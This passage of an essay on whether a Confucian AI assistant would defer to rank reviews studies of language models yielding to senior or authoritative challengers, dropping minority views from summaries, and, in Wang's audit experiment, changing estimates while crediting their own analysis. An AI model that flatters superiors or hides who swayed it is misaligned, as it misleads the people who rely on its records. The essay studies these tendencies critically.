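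Higher-status characters also changed the other character's mind more often in all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 points, and the larger models generally showed smaller gaps. GPT-5 judged both persuasion and compliance, and human annotators agreed with its compliance verdicts in 80 per cent of cases. Relying on this judge is a weakness when gaps are only two or three points, although errors that were equally common in both conditions would be more likely to hide a real gap than to create a false one. The six models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5, are at least a generation behind the current ones.

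### Trusted sources and interested parties

People also defer to whoever seems likely to be right. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, some with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that had been correct without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five models whose weights are public, a tentative suggestion caused the fewest errors and a verified source the most, so the models were responding to how authoritative the note sounded.

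A wrong answer had much less effect in most models when the user proposed it and claimed to be an expert. To find out why, Kumar and Chopra identified one pattern of internal activity that went with endorsements from sources and another that went with endorsements from users, then removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by about 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. Two other model families gave similar results.

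The experiment concerns the credibility of sources, not social rank, so the 88 per cent is not evidence that models defer to elders. It does show that deference in a language model is not a single tendency. Training a model not to flatter its users may leave its deference to documents unchanged. Researchers also cannot infer from either result how the model treats an elder, a manager or a husband. Rank could still influence a Confucian assistant if it looked up passages from the classics and treated them as authoritative. But Kumar and Chopra tested facts, so their results do not establish whether a model would accept a norm from the *Nei Ze* as readily as it accepts a wrong date.

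Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, varied both the challenger's rank and their interest in the outcome, and used much newer models. (Wang works at a business school and is not the philosopher Huaiyu Wang.) Twelve versions of GPT-6, Claude, Gemma and Qwen played a senior associate in an audit firm. Each first estimated a figure in the accounts of a fictional manufacturer, such as how much the company should set aside for customers who would not pay. A challenger then said that the estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason. This was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer of the same rank from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

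The table shows how much more the first three challengers moved the estimate than a neutral request to confirm it did, in eight of the twelve versions. Movement is measured as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's expectation. Negative numbers mean the estimate moved less than it did after the neutral request.

| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer |
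|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.8, with reasoning | 22.2 | 12.4 | 29.7 |

The partner shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve versions, and the fellow associate and the outside reviewer each did so in seven. The CFO had much less influence. When the CFO pushed for the figure that suited the client, no version of GPT-6, Opus or Sonnet lowered its estimate in any trial, although Haiku did so in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. Human auditors in the classic experiments, by contrast, gave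 way to superiors and clients but not to their peers.

Rank still made a difference in some of the models. In six of the twelve versions, the partner moved the estimate significantly more than the fellow associate did, and in Sonnet nearly all the movement came from the partner. But a partner's job is to direct and review the associate's work, so this extra weight could reflect functional authority. The models also treated the partner more leniently. Nearly all the GPT-6 and Claude models flagged the CFO's hint of a job as a threat to their independence, but Opus never flagged the partner's hint of a promotion this way, and Sonnet almost never did. The accounting profession's code makes the same distinction, but a manager's hint of a promotion can also corrupt a judgment.

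These results disagree on how much rank matters. A title produced a gap of 35 points in Barkett's small model and gaps of 2 to 4 points in the compliance test by Vijjini and colleagues, while Wang could not distinguish partner from peer in half the versions. Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. A film rating has no obviously correct value, so a model can shift it slightly without making a clear error, whereas models are trained heavily to refuse unsafe requests. A model's age may also matter, but it does not explain everything, since Gemma 4 and Opus 5.5 differed enormously in the same 2026 experiment.

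In the household case, Wang's findings might even favour the daughter-in-law. The grandfather wants the early dinner for himself, so he resembles the CFO more than the partner, though she also has an interest in the late dinner. He might do better if he claimed to speak for the whole family, because he would then look disinterested.

He might also appeal to caution. GPT-6 and Opus gave way almost only toward the more conservative estimate. If they behave similarly outside accounting, "the streets are dangerous after dark" could be a more effective argument against her attending the class than "I am the eldest". Families have often presented restrictions on women as protection. An audit experiment can't establish whether the models would respond this way, but a developer could test it in an afternoon.

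### A test that would isolate status

A household experiment could separate status from functional authority more cleanly. Suppose the daughter-in-law plans the meals, and neither the grandfather (`G`) nor her husband's younger brother (`B`) has any responsibility for them. Each man makes the same request for dinner at six in the same words. If `O` is the percentage of trials in which the assistant does what he asks, the effect of seniority is:

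`S = O(G) − O(B)`

If the assistant moved dinner for the grandfather in 40 trials out of 100 and for the brother in 25, `S` would be 15 percentage points. The researchers could then make either man responsible for the meals, to see how much an assigned task affects the assistant's decision.

To test a Confucian design, they would have to run the experiment again with Confucian instructions:

`E = S(Confucian instructions) − S(neutral instructions)`

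`E` is how much the instructions change the effect of seniority. If the assistant now obeyed the grandfather in 60 trials and the brother in 30, `S` would rise to 30 and `E` would be 15 points, as the critics expect. But if the instructions stressed the duty to remonstrate, the assistant might obey the grandfather in 30 trials and the brother in 25, and `E` would be minus 10. These numbers are invented, and either result is possible.

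None of the four experiments used Confucian prompts, so none measured `E`. They show that some language models are disposed to defer, but not that a Confucian design would strengthen that disposition. They also did not measure `S`, because their ranks came from workplaces, their sources came from trivia notes, and none of them included a grandfather.

### Levels of respect in Korean and Hindi

An assistant speaking Korean or Hindi must choose how much respect to show whenever it addresses or mentions somebody. In English, it can tell anyone "He wants dinner at six" without indicating how much it respects him. Korean verb endings show the speaker's relationship to the listener, and a separate element, *-si-*, shows respect for the person the sentence is about. Hindi has three words for "you", from the intimate *tū* through *tum* to the respectful *āp*, and speakers use plural forms to show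 respect for an absent person.

Some traditional rules also require an assistant to compare people's status. Under one Korean convention, a child who tells his grandfather that his father has come home leaves out the honorific for the father, because the grandfather outranks him. Modern usage is more relaxed, but an assistant that followed the old convention strictly would have to know everyone's rank in the family before it could tell one member about another.

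*Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) examined honorifics in 10,000 articles from the Hindi and Bengali editions of Wikipedia. The articles used honorific forms for men more often than for women, especially in Hindi, and mostly used plain forms for infamous people and children. The researchers also tested six language models, whose choices differed from Wikipedia's and varied with the task, the language and the kind of person described. A Hindi assistant could therefore speak of a grandfather more respectfully than of his daughter-in-law without being asked to.

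This would be a slight to her, but not yet the kind of deference that matters for her class. The assistant can refuse the grandfather in the most respectful Korean, which many Confucians would regard as good *li*. A designer can also have it use the same respectful level for every adult in the house, so that the forms don't track rank. It is still uncertain whether the forms affect its decisions. In the novels and letters from which a model learns Korean, the person addressed with honorifics is often also the one who gets his way, and the model may have learned to associate the two. Researchers could test this by giving it the same request at two levels of politeness.

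### How deference could entrench rank

An assistant's deference to status matters more because its effects can outlast the occasion. Systems keep records, and other people and systems rely on those records.

Suppose a letter from the clinic gives the grandfather's appointment as Wednesday. The daughter-in-law enters it in the calendar, he insists that it is on Thursday, and the assistant changes the entry. The calendar now shows only "clinic, Thursday", with no sign that anybody disagreed. When the clinic rings on Wednesday to ask where he is, the family may well blame the person who was supposed to take him.

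Wang's experiment supports the part of this story in which the disagreement disappears. Models that changed their estimates usually worked out the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the person who had objected. A later reader would mistake the partner's opinion for the model's own analysis. Firms often have a human review an AI's work to get two independent judgments, but here they would get only one. Wang warns that AI agents reviewing one another could also converge through deference and leave a record that looks like agreement.

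The next step is a conjecture, since Wang did not retrain any models on such records. A new system trained on them could learn that senior people are usually right. Suppose the grandfather and his daughter-in-law disagree about 100 dates, and each is right about 50. If the assistant sides with him 60 per cent of the time, regardless of who is right, 30 of his 50 mistakes stay in the calendar. A new assistant that treated the calendar as correct would conclude that he is right 60 per cent of the time.

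The effect depends on how the new assistant uses this figure. If it sides with him in 60 of the next 100 disagreements, the bias persists but does not grow. If it always sides with whoever is more likely to be right, it sides with him in all 100, including the 50 in which he is wrong. The first system's modest tendency then becomes a fixed rule in the second, much as a family habit did in the clinic schedule. Human families and firms also turn tendencies into rules, but a company can install the same assistant in a million homes, and Barkett worries that status patterns could spread through AI systems much faster than they form among people.

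The loop is easier to break on questions of fact, because someone, such as the clinic, will eventually call about a mistake. But if the assistant serves dinner at six for a year because the grandfather prefers it, the record contains no error to discover, and a later system would have evidence only that the family eats at six. The loop is therefore likely to last longest on questions about who should give way, which are the ones that most worry Confucian critics.

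Wang suggests instructing models to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence rather than a reason to change their answer. The experiment did not test whether this works. It would help with the appointment, since the grandfather could not produce a letter that said Thursday. It would help less with dinner, where the only evidence is his preference. Wang's other proposal, to record every challenge and override, would be more useful there. An entry such as "six o'clock, at the grandfather's request; clashes with the Tuesday class" records the disagreement, while "dinner, 6 p.m." looks as if the family had agreed.

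## Harmony, conformity and dissent

Harmony is among the highest Confucian ideals, and critics expect a Confucian machine to pursue it in the easiest way, by leaving disagreement out of its records. Many entries would then look like "dinner, 6 p.m.", with no sign of whether anyone had objected to the time. The machine would also tend to favour the majority, since repeating what most people already think disappoints the fewest people.

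Language models lean towards majority opinion even without Confucian instructions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised public opinion. In one part, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs, another 1,000 described how AI had changed their lives, and all said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's opinion. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought they were in the minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Between randomly drawn groups, scores differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

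Most models also did worse on opinions that a program had picked out as unusual in content, though most of these came from people other than those who felt outnumbered. People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly, and a summariser easily drops a remark that begins "I'm not sure". The models did worse on unusual arguments because they concentrated on common ones. The gaps are small, the scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters, and the models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, now have successors. But nobody had told these models to seek harmony, and doing so might strengthen a tendency they already had.

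Training could also strengthen conformity. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that fair deliberation may be at odds with what users reward, which is often validation and avoiding conflict. It recommends judging AI systems for deliberation by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction.

### Soup and water

Defenders reply that the critics have confused the Chinese word *he* (harmony among things that differ) with *tong* (sameness or mere agreement). In *Analects* 13.23, Confucius says that the gentleman seeks *he* and not *tong*, while the petty person does the opposite. He doesn't explain the difference, but two speeches attributed to earlier ministers do.

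In 522 BCE, Duke Jing of Qi came back from a hunt and remarked that only his favourite, Liangqiu Ju, was in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying answered that Ju was merely the same as the duke. *Mixing water with water* (2013) reproduces the exchange from the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, in David Schaberg's translation. Yan Ying compares harmony to a stew, for which the cook combines water, fire, salt, plum vinegar, fish and meat, adding what is lacking and toning down what is too strong. Similarly, a good minister improves the ruler's decisions by pointing out any fault in a plan the ruler approves and any merit in one he rejects. Because Ju only repeats the duke's yes or no, Yan Ying asks, "If you were to complement water with water, who could eat it?"

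Yan Ying's minister must defend what is right in an unpopular proposal and criticize what is wrong in a popular one, so he is not a contrarian. A designer could give a machine this instruction almost word for word.

Shi Bo, a court scribe of the eighth century BCE, makes a broader argument in the *Guoyu* ("Discourses of the States"). When a duke asks him whether the Zhou dynasty will fall, he says he thinks it will, because the king has given up *he* (harmony) for *tong* (sameness). He argues that earth mixed with metal, wood, water and fire yields all sorts of things, but like added to like yields nothing new and eventually runs out. A single note does not make music, nor a single flavour a meal. The early kings therefore married outside their own families and chose ministers who would remonstrate with them. Yan Ying's complaint was that flatterers lead to bad decisions, and Shi Bo adds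 that a court full of them cannot renew itself.

By this standard, a machine that omits the minority's case has failed as a Confucian adviser, because it has behaved like Ju. Xunzi called this failure fawning, and AI researchers call much the same fault sycophancy. *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (Chenyang Li, 2008) quotes him as saying that harmonising with others by goodness is reasonable accommodation, but harmonising with them by wickedness is fawning.

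The philosopher Li, who has done more than most to explain *he* (harmony) in English, describes it as something people must keep making, by conscious effort, out of differences that remain. It is neither "perfect agreement" nor a natural state that people return to when they stop quarrelling. Each party limits the others and also gives them room to flourish, so Li considers monopoly and hegemony contrary to the spirit of harmony. In the household with the calendar, peace would not amount to harmony if only the daughter-in-law ever adjusted. The grandfather would have to adjust too, perhaps by eating at eight on Tuesdays and at six on other days.

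Mutual adjustment still leaves open how far each side should move. Li cites a classical passage on harmony in the family in which the husband should be appropriate and the wife deferential, so both adjust, but hardly equally. Li attributes this to the patriarchal society in which Confucianism developed and wants to make marriage an equal partnership. That correction comes from a belief in equality, since harmony does not require equal parts, just as a stew can be well balanced with very little salt. In *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020), the philosopher David Wong looks for ways harmony and the freedom to think differently can support each other, but accepts that they may always come into conflict.

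### Who may object, and to whom

Confucians also made dissent a duty. In *Analects* 13.15, Duke Ding asks whether a single saying could ruin a state. Confucius answers with a ruler's remark that his only pleasure in ruling is that nobody contradicts him. This does no harm if the ruler is right, but if he is wrong, the remark comes close to ruining the state. Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, chapter 15 of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, specifies how many critics a superior needs. An emperor who governs badly will still keep his realm if he has seven ministers who object. A prince needs five, a great officer three, a lesser officer a friend, and a father a son.

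Xunzi goes furthest, with his rule to follow the Way rather than the lord, and *yi* rather than the father. He lists three kinds of order that a filial son should disobey without waiting for his father to change his mind: those that would endanger his parents, those that would disgrace them, and those that would require him to act like a beast.

Critics answer that most of this dissent comes from people with a recognised position and is addressed to a superior, who still decides. The stew analogy supports them, because the cook alone decides the seasoning. Yan Ying advises ministers to speak frankly, but he promises that ordinary people will then lose the desire to contend, and he quotes an ode that praises silence. The *Classic of Filial Piety* also supports them, because it says that a bad emperor keeps his throne if he listens to seven ministers who criticise him.

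A story just before the stew shows how much a low-ranking person could refuse and on what grounds. During the hunt, the duke summoned a gamekeeper by waving a bow, and had him arrested when he didn't come. The gamekeeper explained that a bow was the signal for an officer and a leather cap the signal for a gamekeeper, so he had not dared to approach. The duke released him. He had defied a ruler successfully on a point of protocol, but if he had objected to the hunt itself, he would have had no such defence under *li*. According to the chronicle, Confucius approved of him and said that keeping to one's office is better than keeping to the Way, which is nearly the reverse of Xunzi's rule.

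The most detailed criticism concerns the family. In *How Remonstration Fails*, Sarkissian (2023) argues that remonstrance works on reasonable parents but fails with stubborn ones, who need it most. Chapter 15 of the *Classic of Filial Piety* requires a son to speak up but doesn't say what he should do if his father ignores him. In the *Elder Dai's Ritual Record*, a disciple of Confucius says that such a son should do what his parents want as if it were his own idea. Mencius tells of Kuang Zhang, who demanded goodness of his father and was banished from his presence. Kuang then sent away his own wife and children, apparently to punish himself. Mencius treats him kindly, but thinks that fathers and sons should not demand goodness of each other because it damages their affection.

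Paul Goldin cited chapter 15 as the best evidence that filial piety was never meant to produce obedient subjects. Sarkissian replies that no single passage could prove this, and that for nearly every text in favour of remonstrance there is another that favours pleasing one's parents or blaming oneself. Xunzi's rule is the clear exception, but Sarkissian considers him a minor figure in the later tradition. That seems right, but Xunzi's limited influence matters less to a designer, who is free to adopt his rule anyway.

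The advice in the *Elder Dai's Ritual Record* is especially bad for a machine. A son who carries out his father's plan as if it were his own hides his objection and his reasons for it. An assistant that did the same would produce the misleading record that worried the critics.

### A Confucian profile without dissent

One method for giving language models a set of values has already lost the distinction between *he* and *tong*. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model express several values at once without retraining it. They described the values with a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise ten basic values, each with its own goal. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The table follows the order of the circle, so the values in its first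 and last rows are also neighbours.

| Schwartz value | Goal | Profile in PICACO |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | Confucianism |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Confucianism |
| Conformity | restraint of acts that may upset others or break social norms | Confucianism |
| Security | safety, harmony and stability | Confucianism |
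| Power | status and control over people and resources | neither |
| Achievement | success by social standards | neither |
| Hedonism | pleasure | modern liberalism |
| Stimulation | novelty and challenge | modern liberalism |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | modern liberalism |
| Universalism | understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and nature | modern liberalism |

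The two profiles occupy opposite arcs of the circle and have nothing in common. Independent thought and tolerance both went to the liberals.

Jiang and colleagues derived the Confucian profile from the five constant virtues. They equated *ren* with Benevolence, *li* with Tradition and *yi* with Conformity, and assigned wisdom and trustworthiness to Security. Equating *yi* with Conformity is the strangest choice. They describe *yi* as moral insight that goes beyond following rules, but in the next sentence compare it to Conformity because it requires people to adjust to social expectations. Xunzi used the same word to explain why a son may disobey. His rule that sons should follow *yi* and not their fathers would make little sense if *yi* meant conformity.

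Schwartz's scheme lists harmony only under Security, next to stability, although Li describes harmony as a tension that people have to keep working at. *Like mixing water with water* (2009) quotes Yuri Pines's translation of the stew speech, in which Ju "conforms". Schwartz's Conformity is not quite *tong*, since it includes ordinary consideration for other people's feelings. But Ju would probably score well on it, while Yan Ying, who contradicted a duke in front of the duke's favourite, probably would not.

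The method searches for an instruction that makes a model's answers express all the chosen values. It starts from a simple one, such as an instruction to embody Security and Conformity, and has the model answer 50 sample questions. A second model scores each answer on each value. The program keeps the best ten answers to each question, generates new instructions, and selects the one most likely to produce answers like those it kept. It repeats this up to ten times. In simplified form, the quantity it tries to maximise is:

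`TC(V, y) = I(v1; y) + … + I(vK; y) − I(V; y)`

Here `V` is the set of `K` values, `v1` to `vK`, and `y` is the answer. `I` is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The sum rewards answers in which every value is recognisable. The subtracted term in practice penalises answers that merely copy wording from the examples.

This procedure cannot correct a bad label. If the scoring model rates Conformity by whether an answer avoids upsetting people, answers that raise an awkward objection will tend to lose points on one of the four Schwartz values in the Confucian profile, and the search will move away from instructions that encourage such answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, the method raised the average score on the profile from 3.41 to 3.79 out of 5. This is an improvement in expressing Confucianism only if the four values describe it fairly. Jiang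 and colleagues also found that some high-scoring answers did little more than name the values, so they adjusted the scores for relevance to the question.

They were testing whether a model can balance several values, and the Confucian profile was only one of five test cases. They admit that equating liberalism with Hedonism may oversimplify liberalism. But a developer who wanted a Confucian assistant could easily use the profile as it is, and would get the machine that the critics describe.

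A profile truer to *he* would keep Benevolence, and also Tradition for the forms in which people speak to one another. It would replace Conformity with Self-direction, because a minister must form an independent opinion before offering one, and add Universalism for its tolerance of people who differ. Security would become a hoped-for result, as it was for Yan Ying, who expected frank advice to lead to calm government. Self-direction and Universalism both come from the "modern liberalism" profile, which suggests that the contrast between the profiles depends largely on how Jiang and colleagues defined them.

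Even this profile would be incomplete, because Schwartz's values are the motives of one person, whereas harmony (*he*) is a relation among several. A kind, independent and tolerant assistant could still write a summary that leaves somebody out. The designer would need to add Yan Ying's instruction to report the faults in what the superior approves and the merits in what the superior rejects.

### Two summaries of one committee

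Suppose the daughter-in-law's Tuesday class is at an adult education centre run by a committee of seven. The chair proposes moving all the evening classes to the afternoon. Five members, including the chair, are in favour because the change would save $8,000 a year and make staffing easier. The other two point out that 31 of the 40 evening students have daytime jobs and could not come. Each student pays $300 a year, so losing those 31 would cost $9,300, more than the move would save. They also object that nobody has asked the students.

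An assistant aiming at *tong* might write this:

> The committee had a constructive discussion and supported moving evening classes to the afternoon, which would save $8,000 a year and make staffing easier. Members said access for all students is important.

One aiming at *he* might write this:

> Five members, including the chair, want to move evening classes to the afternoon, to save $8,000 a year and make staffing easier. Two disagree. They say that 31 of the 40 evening students work during the day, and that losing them would cost $9,300 in fees. They also object that nobody has asked the students. The five have not yet answered the point about fees.

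Every sentence in the first summary is defensible, so a check for factual errors would pass it. It even alludes to the minority, whose argument has become a remark about access that nobody on the committee would dispute. A test for *he* therefore has to ask whether the minority's reasons survive in the output. To apply it, researchers could list the reasons each side gave, show the summary to someone who missed the meeting, and count how many of them that person can restate:

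| | Majority's reasons | Minority's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Summary aiming at *tong* | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Summary aiming at *he* | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The two dissenters should also read the summary, because an assistant can repeat an argument in words that make it sound foolish. For a consultation with thousands of contributions, the researchers would have to count distinct reasons rather than individual comments; otherwise no summary of a readable length could pass.

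To test whether the assistant is responding to rank or to numbers, the researchers could give it the same discussion with the chair as one of the two dissenters. If the summary now includes the point about fees, the assistant had left it out before because of who was making it, which is status-sensitive deference. If the point is still missing, the assistant is probably favouring the majority.

Passing the test doesn't give the minority any power. The chair can read the second summary and close the evening classes anyway, just as a ruler could thank Yan Ying and do as he liked. The critics of remonstrance are right about that, and the classical texts offer little remedy short of removing the ruler. But the minutes would contain the $9,300 figure, and anyone who wondered a year later why the savings had not appeared could find it there.

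The test also covers only people who spoke. The daughter-in-law is a student and has no seat on the committee, so a summary of its meeting will leave out her reasons unless a member happened to give them. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to invent characters who raise the perspectives missing from a discussion. This resembles the practice of Shi Bo's kings, who looked outside their own families for what they lacked. But the paper acknowledges earlier research which found that models tend to be worse at predicting minority views and can caricature the groups they imitate. An invented evening student might complain about bus timetables when the real ones are worried about childcare. There are only 40 evening students on the register, so the assistant would do better to suggest that the committee write to them.

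## When a ruler loses the right to be obeyed

Yan Ying could only advise his duke, who was free to ignore him. Two centuries later, Mencius told kings directly that a bad ruler could lose his ministers, his throne or his life. His conversations with them are the strongest textual evidence against the charge that Confucianism teaches unconditional obedience.

### What Mencius told kings

In the Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang II*, Mencius asks King Xuan of Qi how a man should treat a friend who promised to look after his family but let them go cold and hungry. The king says the man should cast him off. Mencius then asks about a chief judge who cannot control his officers, and the king says he would dismiss him. When Mencius asks what to do about a badly governed kingdom, the king looks around and changes the subject. Mencius treats kingship as a job that a person keeps only if he does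 it.

Later the king raises the hardest case, asking whether a minister may kill his sovereign, as Tang and Wu, two Confucian heroes, had been vassals of the kings they overthrew. Mencius replies that a man who violates *ren* and *yi* is a "mere fellow", and says he has heard of the execution of the fellow Zhou but not of the killing of a sovereign. (This Zhou was the last king of the Shang dynasty, and his name is unrelated to that of the Zhou dynasty, which replaced it.) When Han Fei called Tang and Wu murderers of their masters, he assumed that the two tyrants were still masters, which Mencius denies.

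In *Li Lou II* (Chinese Text Project), Mencius also tells King Xuan that ministers' loyalty depends on how their ruler treats them. If he regards them as his hands and feet, they will regard him as their belly and heart. If he regards them as dogs and horses, he is just another man to them, and if he regards them as dirt or grass, he is a robber and an enemy. The king then asks how a ruler must behave if his former ministers are to wear mourning for him, as *li* required. Mencius answers that a good ruler takes his ministers' advice. When one of them leaves, the ruler has him escorted to the border and waits three years before taking back his land. A minister owes no mourning to a ruler who tries to arrest him and takes the land the day he leaves. Mencius is therefore doing more than predicting that mistreated ministers will be resentful. He holds that a ruler's breach releases a minister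 from at least one duty, a question his list of the Five Relations left open.

In the most famous of these sayings, in the Chinese Text Project's *Jin Xin II*, Mencius ranks the people first, the spirits of the land and grain second and the ruler last. A regional prince who endangers the spirits' altars is replaced. The spirits are also replaced if droughts or floods come despite proper sacrifices. But Mencius is ranking their importance, and he does not explain who replaces the prince.

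### The Mandate of Heaven

The belief that a king could lose his throne through misrule was about seven hundred years old by Mencius's time. Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, describes how the Zhou, a border people, conquered the Shang in about 1045 BCE and justified the conquest by the Mandate of Heaven. Heaven, the highest power in their religion, gives one house the right to rule and withdraws it for misrule. In a speech in the *Book of Documents*, the Duke of Zhou reminds the defeated Shang officers that their own ancestors had taken the Mandate from the Xia dynasty. Another speech warns the young Zhou king to learn from the fall of both houses, because his own could lose the Mandate in the same way.

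Mencius looks for Heaven's choice in what people do, because Heaven does not speak. In the Chinese Text Project's *Wan Zhang I*, he denies that the sage-king Yao gave the throne to his minister Shun, since only Heaven can give it. Shun assisted Yao for 28 years, and when Yao died, Shun withdrew to make way for Yao's son. But the princes went to Shun's court, litigants brought him their cases, and singers sang about him. Mencius quotes the line "Heaven sees according as my people see", from a speech traditionally ascribed to King Wu on his way to fight the Shang. He adds that if Shun had moved into Yao's palace and pressured the son, that would have been usurpation.

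In practice, nobody could easily check a claim to the Mandate until the fighting was over, when a successful rebel founded a dynasty and a failed one was considered a bandit. Eno notes that the accounts of the last Shang king as a bestial tyrant come from the Zhou, who overthrew him.

King Xuan argued from success in this way after his army conquered the neighbouring state of Yan in fifty days. He said that human strength alone could not have won so quickly, and that Heaven would punish him if he did not keep Yan. Mencius told him to keep it only if its people were pleased. They had welcomed his army with food and drink because they hoped for relief, Mencius said, and they would turn again if he made their lives worse. The king's troops killed and imprisoned people and pulled down the ancestral temple, and Yan rebelled. The people's approval was a better test than victory, but the king could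 learn the result only after he had invaded.

Later emperors owed their thrones to past rebellions but did not want new ones. Two courtiers of Emperor Jing of the Han (r. 157–141 BCE) argued over whether Tang and Wu had received the Mandate or murdered their kings. One compared a bad king to a worn-out hat, which still belongs on the head. The other asked whether the founder of the Han had then been wrong to replace the Qin. The emperor stopped the debate, and according to the historian Sima Qian, no scholar dared to take up the question again. In the fourteenth century the founder of the Ming, who had also taken power by rebellion, cut passages from the *Mencius*.

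### Whether the people may rebel

A king may deserve to be overthrown even if his subjects have no right to overthrow him. Many scholars, including Tu Wei-ming, believe that Mencius gave subjects that right. Lo (2020), in *The Right of Self-Defense in Confucianism*, calls it common knowledge that he approved of revolution and tyrannicide. Tiwald (2008), in *A Right of Rebellion in the Mengzi?*, disagrees. (Mengzi is Mencius's Chinese name.) The people have such a right only if their own judgments about when and how to rebel help make a rebellion legitimate, and Tiwald argues that in Mencius they do not.

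One of Tiwald's arguments concerns who may act. In *Gong Sun Chou II* (Chinese Text Project), an official of Qi asks whether Yan may be attacked, and Mencius says it may. After the invasion, Mencius denies having advised it. He says that if the official had asked *who* might attack Yan, he would have answered that only a "minister of Heaven" might. Likewise, he says, a murderer may deserve death, but only the chief judge may execute him. The defence is awkward because Mencius held a high post in Qi, and Eno thinks the king lured Mencius into seeming to approve. Still, the distinction between deserving punishment and having the standing to inflict it is sound.

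On Tiwald's reading, no commoner can be a minister of Heaven. When people love someone as children love their parents, their love proves that Heaven has chosen him, and he earns that love by governing well. Commoners don't govern, so even a potential sage among them has to endure the tyrant until a suitable noble appears.

Tiwald also argues that the people supply evidence but do not make the decision. They show which ruler they prefer by where they farm and trade and whom they sing about. Tiwald compares this to market research rather than an election. A farmer who moves to a state with lower taxes has judged where he will live better, but has formed no opinion about revolution. Mencius's advice on appointments fits this account. When all the people say an officer is unfit, the king should look into the case and decide for himself. Mencius also says that people who are shut out of their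 ruler's pleasures are wrong to condemn him, though the ruler is also wrong not to share them.

Tiwald sees advantages in this arrangement. People usually know more about how well they are living than about the political causes, and a government can deceive them more easily about its courage than about whether they have eaten.

The best reply comes from a reader's comment on the blog discussion *Rethinking Confucian Sovereignty*. A dog that bites the man who kicks it shows him how he should treat it without making a political choice, but the people who accept a sovereign in Mencius do seem to choose, and their choice is the sign. This is persuasive about Shun, the dead king's chief minister, because litigants who took their cases to him rather than to the king's son had judged who was fairer. But it answers only Tiwald's argument about evidence. The litigants were choosing between two possible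 successors to a dead king, and none of them took up arms.

Recent work on an older case supports Tiwald. *Shuwu's Tragedy* (Tao, 2026) examines the murder of Shuwu in 632 BCE by his brother, Duke Cheng of Wey. Shuwu had governed in the duke's absence and was about to return the throne. The minister Yuan Xuan fled and accused the duke before Duke Wen of Jin, the most powerful lord of the time, and more killings followed in Wey. Neo-Confucian commentators debated whether a minister had any right to denounce his ruler, even though Yuan Xuan had appealed to a higher lord rather than leading a revolt. Tao asks whether punishing a tyrant or restoring order should come first.

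In *作为“备用机制”的儒家权利* ("Confucian Rights as a 'Fallback Apparatus'"), Tiwald argues that the classical right to resist tyrants belongs mainly to great nobles such as Tang and Wu. Tiwald still thinks a modern Confucian state may do best to recognise people's rights in its institutions, as a fallback when family care and custom fail.

### Refusal, withdrawal and removal

Even on Tiwald's reading, Mencius did not teach unconditional obedience. He allowed three kinds of resistance and required a different standing for each:

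| Act | Who may do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an order | anyone, even a forester | the order is improper |
| Withdrawing from service | ministers and officers | the ruler ignores repeated remonstrance, or kills the innocent |
| Removing the ruler | ministers of the royal family, a minister of Heaven, or a minister with the purpose of Yi Yin | the ruler has great faults and will not listen, or is a tyrant |

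Refusing a ruler requires the least standing. In the Chinese Text Project's *Jin Xin I*, Mencius tells people in general not to do what their own sense of *yi* forbids. He also retells the story of the gamekeeper who ignored the duke's signal. In his version the duke means to kill the man, and Mencius argues that if a gamekeeper may refuse an improper summons, a man of virtue certainly may. A disciple objects that Confucius would answer his prince's call without waiting for his carriage. Mencius replies that Confucius held an office and the prince had called him on its business. This reply is very close to the idea of functional authority.

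The difference between withdrawing and removing is clearest in *Wan Zhang II* (Chinese Text Project), where King Xuan asks about chief ministers. Mencius says that those related to the ruler should remonstrate if he has great faults, and dethrone him if he repeatedly refuses to listen. The king turns pale, or at least changes colour, and asks about the others. They should remonstrate too, Mencius says, and then leave. In the notation of Williams and colleagues, with `A` as the ruler and `B` as the minister, the two rules are:

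`{ruler_of(A, B), minister_of(B, A)} ∧ {faults(A), ignores_remonstrance(A, B)} ⇒ leave(B, A)`

`{ruler_of(A, B), minister_of(B, A), royal_kin_of(B, A)} ∧ {great_faults(A), ignores_remonstrance(A, B)} ⇒ dethrone(B, A)`

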